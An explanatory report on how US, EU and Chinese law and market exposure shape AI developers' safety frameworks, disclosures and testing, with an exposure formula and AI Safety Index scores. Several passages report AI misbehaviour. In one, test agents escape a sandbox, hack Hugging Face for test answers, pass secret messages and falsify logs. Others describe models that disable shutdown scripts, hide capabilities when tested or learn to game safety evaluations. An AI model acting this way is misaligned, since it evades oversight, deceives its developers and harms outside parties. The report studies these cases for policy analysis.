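# How jurisdiction and regulatory exposure shape AI developers' safety practice

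## What regulatory exposure is and how safety practice is measured

Regulatory exposure is the cost an artificial intelligence (AI) developer can expect from law, enforcement and lost market access if it leaves out a safety measure. This cost varies widely between companies. The firms that build the most capable AI models are based in the United States, China and Europe, sell to different customers in different countries, and publish very different amounts about how they test their models for danger. Some companies also started with safety as their stated purpose. When one developer takes more precautions than another, the reason may therefore be its own aims, its legal and commercial setting, or both.

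Home country alone explains less about an AI company's safety practice than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies, and three failed: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral came last, although the European Union has some of the most developed AI law in the world. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also American, came first and second, while xAI came seventh. Still, law seems to have some effect, since five of the nine companies published or updated fuller safety documents as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached.

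The even spread of failures is partly due to how the Institute chose its companies. It wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and selected five American firms, three Chinese and one European. With groups this small, a single failing company produces a failure rate of 20% for the American group and 100% for the European one.

### Developers, documents and markets

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines the term more precisely, by computing power (text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under the Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.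 A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Most of the Act's heavier duties apply to these large developers.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated risk level. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks go by different names, but most contain capability thresholds, tests for whether a model has crossed one, and steps the developer will take if it has. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" and a "Critical" level. The company placed GPT-5.5 at High for biological and chemical risks, a level that calls for extra safeguards.

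Developers publish a model card with a particular model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests, and often call longer ones system cards. The card also records how the company applied its framework, which is a standing policy, to that model. For example, the GPT-5.5 card compares the model with a group of 19 PhD holders on 108 short questions about laboratory protocols. Companies were already publishing these cards when California passed SB 53, which lets a developer use one to meet its reporting duty for a new model.

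A developer's home jurisdiction is the country or state whose law binds it because it is based there. A target market is a country or region where a developer offers its products, and whose rules can bind it even if it is based elsewhere. The EU is home to Mistral and a target market for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the powers of the European Commission, the EU's executive, apply to all three. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

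Disclosure is what a developer tells the public or a regulator about safety, and practice is what it does. The two can differ, since a company may test its models carefully and publish nothing, or publish a commitment and later stop following it. Disclosures also differ in who receives them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies the EU and California as the two jurisdictions whose rules refer to safety frameworks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties under its AI Act, and companies that sign it must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to put theirs on a public website.

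Published commitments also change over time, often without notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment, and the developers' accounts of their revisions did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently. A weaker commitment also doesn't prove that the developer's testing became weaker. But someone who reads only the latest version or its announcement will have a poor idea of what the company previously promised.

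### Which measures the law requires

Safety measures fall into three groups: those the law requires now, those a company adopts because it expects a law to require them, and those that no current or expected law requires.

The number of required practices has grown quickly. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission of those models and to assess and reduce their systemic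 risks. Chinese rules require algorithm filings, security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content.

Anticipatory measures are harder to identify because the definition depends on motive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by early December 2026. Hiring outside evaluators now is an anticipatory measure if the developer does it because it expects one of these bills to pass, but not if it does it because its engineers want a second opinion. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which makes the motive for such hiring harder to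 determine.

Grants and mentorships for outside safety researchers belong to the last group. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to provide them.

A voluntary safety measure can become compulsory. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Frameworks that were voluntary in 2024 became compulsory in 2026 for any company above the thresholds, but they remain optional in California for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. A list of which companies have frameworks is therefore weak evidence of why they adopted them, unless it also gives the date and the law that applied to each company.

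### Exposure as a formula

Exposure has two parts. For each jurisdiction *j*, let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch and penalise the developer for leaving out the measure, and *F* the penalty. Let *q* be the chance that the developer loses access to that market, and *R* the revenue it would lose. Then:

**Exposure = Σⱼ (pⱼ × Fⱼ) + Σⱼ (qⱼ × Rⱼ)**

A company that responds only to the law adopts a measure when it costs less than this sum, counting the cost of product delays as well as fees and salaries.

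Statutes supply some of the terms. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, and because it applies to worldwide turnover, a company with small European sales can still face a large European fine. The Commission can also restrict access to the market. In China, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and authorities can suspend a service, remove it from app stores or revoke a licence, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules. No statute gives the probabilities, and outsiders have to guess what a company's lawyers believe they are.

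A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter where a company sells. Companies A and B each have a worldwide turnover of €2 billion and are considering whether to have outside experts test a new model before release, at a cost of €10 million. Each cares enough about safety to spend €3 million on such tests without a legal requirement. Company A earns €400 million of its revenue in the EU, which in this example requires the tests. Company B sells only in its home country, which does not require them.

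| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine | 10% × €60 million = €6 million | 0 |
| Expected loss of market | 2% × €400 million = €8 million | 0 |
| Exposure | €14 million | 0 |
| Value it places on the tests for their own sake | €3 million | €3 million |
| Cost of the tests | €10 million | €10 million |
| Decision | Tests | Does not test |

An observer who saw only the decisions would probably call A more conscientious, though the two companies have identical values. The result also depends on enforcement. If both of A's probabilities fall by half under the same statute, its exposure drops to €7 million, and A only just breaks even when the €3 million it would have spent anyway is included.

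A law that may pass adds to a developer's exposure in proportion to its chance of passing. Suppose B's government starts to debate an identical rule, and B estimates a 40% chance that it will pass while the model is on sale. B's expected fine is 40% of €6 million, or €2.4 million. Its expected loss of market is 40% of 2% of €2 billion, or €16 million, because all of its sales are at home. B's exposure is now €18.4 million, which gives it good reason to pay for the tests before any law exists.

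Something like this may have happened in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or issue fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers nonetheless signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. This is the regulator's own account, and providers may have had other reasons to sign, but it is consistent with companies anticipating later enforcement.

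A regulator can see at once that a company has not published a framework, but may need months and access to the model to discover that the company's tests were careless. A company is therefore more likely to be penalized for not publishing a framework than for careless testing. Under the formula, this means exposure will probably change what companies publish sooner than it changes how they work.

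### What the AI Safety Index measures

Testing that expectation requires a measure of safety practice, and the AI Safety Index is among the broadest available. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents such as model cards, company policies and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

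Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades for each of the six domains, then averaged the domain grades into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Home | Overall score | Own safety framework | Answered the survey |
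|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

Even Anthropic's score is only a C+. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Transparent companies may be safer, but their survey answers also gave reviewers more material to credit, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

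The Institute acknowledges the main limit of the Index, which is that reviewers have trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. On biological and chemical risks, for example, reviewers had long summaries of tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the words "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Those words could describe a company that had never run such a test or one that had run many and not published the results. The Institute also could not verify what companies did report, and assumed that official statements were truthful. It left out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because companies rarely reveal them.

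The ranking does change where reviewers had more than company documents to use. The current harms domain draws on outside benchmarks and public incident records, as well as matters such as user privacy and military use. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that scores how well models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get past a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. This index depends even less on company documents, since a company cannot raise its score by publishing a policy. However, it covers only the finished model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure whether the developer protects whistleblowers or would delay a dangerous release.

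The Institute partly allowed for differences in law. It gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese rules in every domain, sorted into binding national law, binding local law, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. In the briefing, the Institute explains that drafts carry no penalties but show companies what is coming and may prompt them to align early. It adds that this different system may partly explain why Chinese companies have made few voluntary commitments. For the West, the Institute matched indicators to provisions of the EU Code of Practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

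Reviewers could use this material as background but did not have to grade by it. Still, the indicators overlap considerably with the statutes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and the Index's indicator for dangerous-capability tests relies on the same kind of evidence. A company that starts to comply can therefore get a better grade without running any more tests.

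## US developers: state transparency laws and federal intervention

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so American developers' safety duties come mainly from the states. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect three months later.

The year before, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Wiener left both requirements out of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

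### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the text defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Bad medical advice from a model would fall outside the definition, however many people it harmed.

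A large developer, one above both the computing and revenue thresholds, must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using its own models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Zhu's study of framework revisions found that developers often left material changes out of their own accounts of what had changed. This rule makes such omissions riskier.

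The Act's main publishing and reporting duties differ in whom they bind and who receives the information:

| Duty | Who it binds | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Review at least once a year |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
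| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

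"Critical safety incident" has a narrow meaning. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

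SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish or silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company.

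However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Engineers on other teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they report a breach of the law but may not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

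The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the Act but face no fine under that clause. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 3%. Even if a single $1 million fine were certain, it would not have persuaded Company A in the earlier example to spend €10 million on tests.

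### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 lets companies write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them because they have much of the technical expertise and the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed rules. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

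Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't require such tests, but if the developer releases a model without them, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it also tells the public that the experts tested the model, it has probably committed a second violation, because the Act bans materially false statements about compliance.

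This arrangement gives each developer some control over its own legal exposure, and therefore a reason to write a vague framework. A company that promises a dozen specific tests can violate the law by skipping any one of them, while a promise of "appropriate" testing is very hard to break. The duty to justify material changes discourages companies with detailed frameworks from making them vaguer, since they would have to explain publicly why they had removed a commitment. It has much less effect on a company whose framework was vague from the start.

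The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The statute alone does not impose that duty. The company's framework, which must describe how the company applies safeguards, could create one, but only if it contained a firm enough promise.

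Compliance with SB 53 is also hard to verify. The law creates no inspectors and requires no audits, so the attorney general has to rely on general investigative powers. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence and are exempt from public records requests. The public will get an annual report with anonymised, combined figures, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from state records how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

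### New York and Illinois

New York has passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois has passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), both closely modelled on California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
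| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Explicit exemption for universities doing academic research | No | Yes | No |
| Incidents to report | Four categories | Same four | Same four |
| Main addition | The original transparency rules | An oversight office | Annual independent audits |

The information on the thresholds and the university exemption comes from side-by-side comparisons by KPMG (2026) and Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The three states' laws have so much in common that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents. Crowell & Moring point to a new Frontier Governance Framework, which its publisher designed for this purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also compares the three laws and supports their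 common approach. It describes mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The audits are the largest difference. Illinois is the first state to require them, Morrison Foerster note in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will check each company against its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised, even if those tests were too weak to find a serious danger.

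Developers have helped decide how much exposure these laws create. California's legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry campaign against the Illinois bill. Some of what these laws require is therefore what the companies were prepared to accept, so the laws are not a purely external pressure on them.

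### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders could easily see which companies had published frameworks, but not whether the companies were following them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach, claiming that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but the group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards are necessary only when a model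 combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a weakness in rules that developers write for themselves. To prove a violation, the attorney general would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised, based on wording OpenAI chose. The company had explained its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. Ambiguous wording also makes a false-statement claim harder to win, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

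An incident at OpenAI seriously tested the incident-reporting rule in July. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AI agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part.

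The state said SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained why the attack was hard to fit into the law's reporting categories. The attack caused no death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack probably did fall outside the purpose of the test, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

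In late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The findings make the deception requirement easier to meet, although the requirement of increased catastrophic risk remains. They also illustrate Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only from an investigation.

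The public learned these details because OpenAI chose to release them. The company gave the investigators access to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may reflect a change of view, but it also fits the company's interests, because OpenAI had already taken on the burden of disclosure and a stricter law would put the same burden on its competitors.

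Enforcement followed on other legal grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

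According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

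The case shows that a developer's legal exposure in its home state goes beyond SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But Bonta is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations and to order OpenAI to change its practices. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, either could matter far more than a $1 million fine. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could still be relevant in such a case.

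Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report six days before the lawsuit. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step but say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing developers, and needs to receive enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state has no adequate response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and could rapidly produce more capable systems. Basic choices remain open, such as how detailed a framework must be and which companies the rules should cover.

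These critics are sympathetic to the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their general support for the approach is therefore less informative than their agreement with outside critics that the state learns too little about serious incidents.

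California adopted laws in 2026 that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Federal policy pulls two ways

The federal government has tried to reduce developers' exposure to state law. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the administration worries overregulation will slow AI development.

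An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government needs a successful court challenge or an act of Congress to override one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. It also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that expects a court challenge to succeed has less reason to invest in compliance, but it remains bound by the law until a court or Congress intervenes.

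The federal government has also intervened against a developer far more forcefully than any state has. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied to access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, including American ones, but its other models stayed available.

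The order cited national security authorities, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Most of what is known about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

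Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement, 18 days after imposing it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce's letter, which lifted the requirement for exports and transfers within the country. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Even a short suspension can cost much more than a fine. If a model earned a steady $5 billion a year, 18 days offline would cost about $247 million in sales, nearly 250 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. This is the loss-of-market term in the exposure formula, and in this case it covered every market at once, including the developer's own country.

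SB 53 specifies which documents a company must publish and when. The Commerce letter, however, was not based on any published standard for how hard a model's safeguards must be to bypass, so a developer could not know in advance how much work would be enough to avoid such an order. The episode gives developers a reason to strengthen their cyber safeguards. It also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with federal officials and to brief them before a release, neither of which would make the model safer.

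The two federal policies do not strictly contradict each other, since an administration can oppose state rules and still act on national security. The Trump administration has also moved towards broader federal oversight. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, and that the press was reporting a widening Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other companies. Still, American developers in 2026 had to plan for a federal government that might free them from state disclosure rules or withdraw their best model at short notice.

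### Same laws, different companies

Being subject to US law at home can explain why US developers all publish a minimum of safety documents. All five US companies in the AI Safety Index have their own safety frameworks, and the other four companies do not. The law is only part of the reason, because companies first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 has made it harder to abandon them.

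Regulatory exposure at home cannot explain why the American companies score so differently. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart in the Index, much more than the 1.15 points between the American average and the average of the other four companies.

Federal and state enforcement does not explain that range either. The government actions of 2026 most visibly affected the two top-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Institute had finished collecting its evidence before the Fable suspension and the Hugging Face attack. Before then, the companies may have expected different levels of scrutiny, but they faced the same published rules.

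Those rules allow developers' safety practices to differ widely. A large developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a short, cautiously worded framework and following it, or by committing to extensive outside testing and carrying it out. The Act does not reward the second choice and makes it legally riskier. A company that commits to more than the minimum must have some other reason, such as customer demands, rules in its foreign markets, pressure from outside critics or its own concern about the risks.

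## Chinese developers: reporting to regulators rather than the public

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The company gives the CAC its safety assessment, test questions and list of blocked words, while the public mostly sees a filing number. In California, by contrast, a frontier developer does not need permission to release a model but must publish a report on it.

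Published documents are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers do. The binding rules deal mainly with what a chatbot says, and much less with whether it could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. In autumn 2026, several Chinese companies began disclosing measures against these severe risks, apparently before any law specifically required them to.

### A chatbot's route to the public

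The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models used only for research or internal work. Providers of services that could shape public opinion, which in practice include any general chatbot, must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

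| Stage | What the regulator receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The provider's identity, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment | A register entry and a general account of how the algorithm works |
| Security assessment and service filing | The assessment report, test questions, blocked keywords and rules for annotating training data | The service's name and filing number |
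| Content labels | An explanation of how the provider labels its output | Visible labels on generated content |
| Incident reports | What happened, the damage and the response | Nothing, unless the company or the regulator chooses to publish it |

The company sends its service filing to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the chatbot with its own questions before passing the application to the national office. The company cannot open the service to the public until the CAC accepts the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence, although it is not officially one. In terms of the exposure formula, a company that skips the assessment is almost certain to lose access to its home market.

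TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to run the assessment in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and test the chatbot on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

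The provider also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of the permitted ones. The second limit prevents a provider from passing by blocking every question that touches on politics.

Users never learn these scores, and the information they do get is more general. DeepSeek, for example, publishes an account of its models' basic principles and training methods, which it presents as protecting users' right to know. Such an account can explain what a language model is, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how a particular model performed in its security assessment.

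The public learns the most at the labeling stage. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on most AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and embed hidden labels identifying the provider in the file data. Online platforms check for the hidden labels. Readers can learn from the labels that an article is AI-generated, but not whether the model that wrote it could also write malware.

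Chinese developers report incidents to the authorities. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Separate rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days California allows for most critical safety incidents, but they apply to events that damage networks, data or services. They would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory without causing such damage.

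### Law, standards and guidance

China's Interim Measures, its AI labelling rules and the technical standard that accompanies those rules are legally binding. The standard for security assessments is formally voluntary, but a provider would be unwise to ignore it because the CAC reviews the assessment and can refuse the filing.

The 31 risks in that standard fall into five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information. The first category includes inciting people to subvert the state, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. No category is devoted to a model's ability to design a pathogen, find unknown software flaws or resist being shut down.

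TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers severe risks. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies, and published it in September. The framework is advisory and carries no penalties.

TC260 describes AI models that altered or disabled the shutdown script when told to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Some broke out of test environments and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The committee warns that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. It also points out that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

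The framework calls for research into shared principles for handling catastrophic AI risks. It also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. It is probably useful to a company's lawyers mainly as a sign of what later rules could contain.

State bodies also run or plan their own tests. In July the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Like the standard for security assessments, it covers 31 risks in five categories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, has run AI safety evaluations since April 2024. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese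 writing on AI, the institute's 2026 round includes tests of AI agents and of the security of coding models.

All of these tests work only if a model behaves the same way once the test is over. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. American developers have this problem too, but it matters more in a system that relies on clearance before release, particularly if few outsiders can see the test results and repeat the tests.

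### How little the companies publish

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis measured how often nine leading Chinese companies publish safety test results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

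| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch (part of the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure but no result clearly tied to the model. Of the 31 results that were clearly tied to a model, 22 appeared only after its launch.

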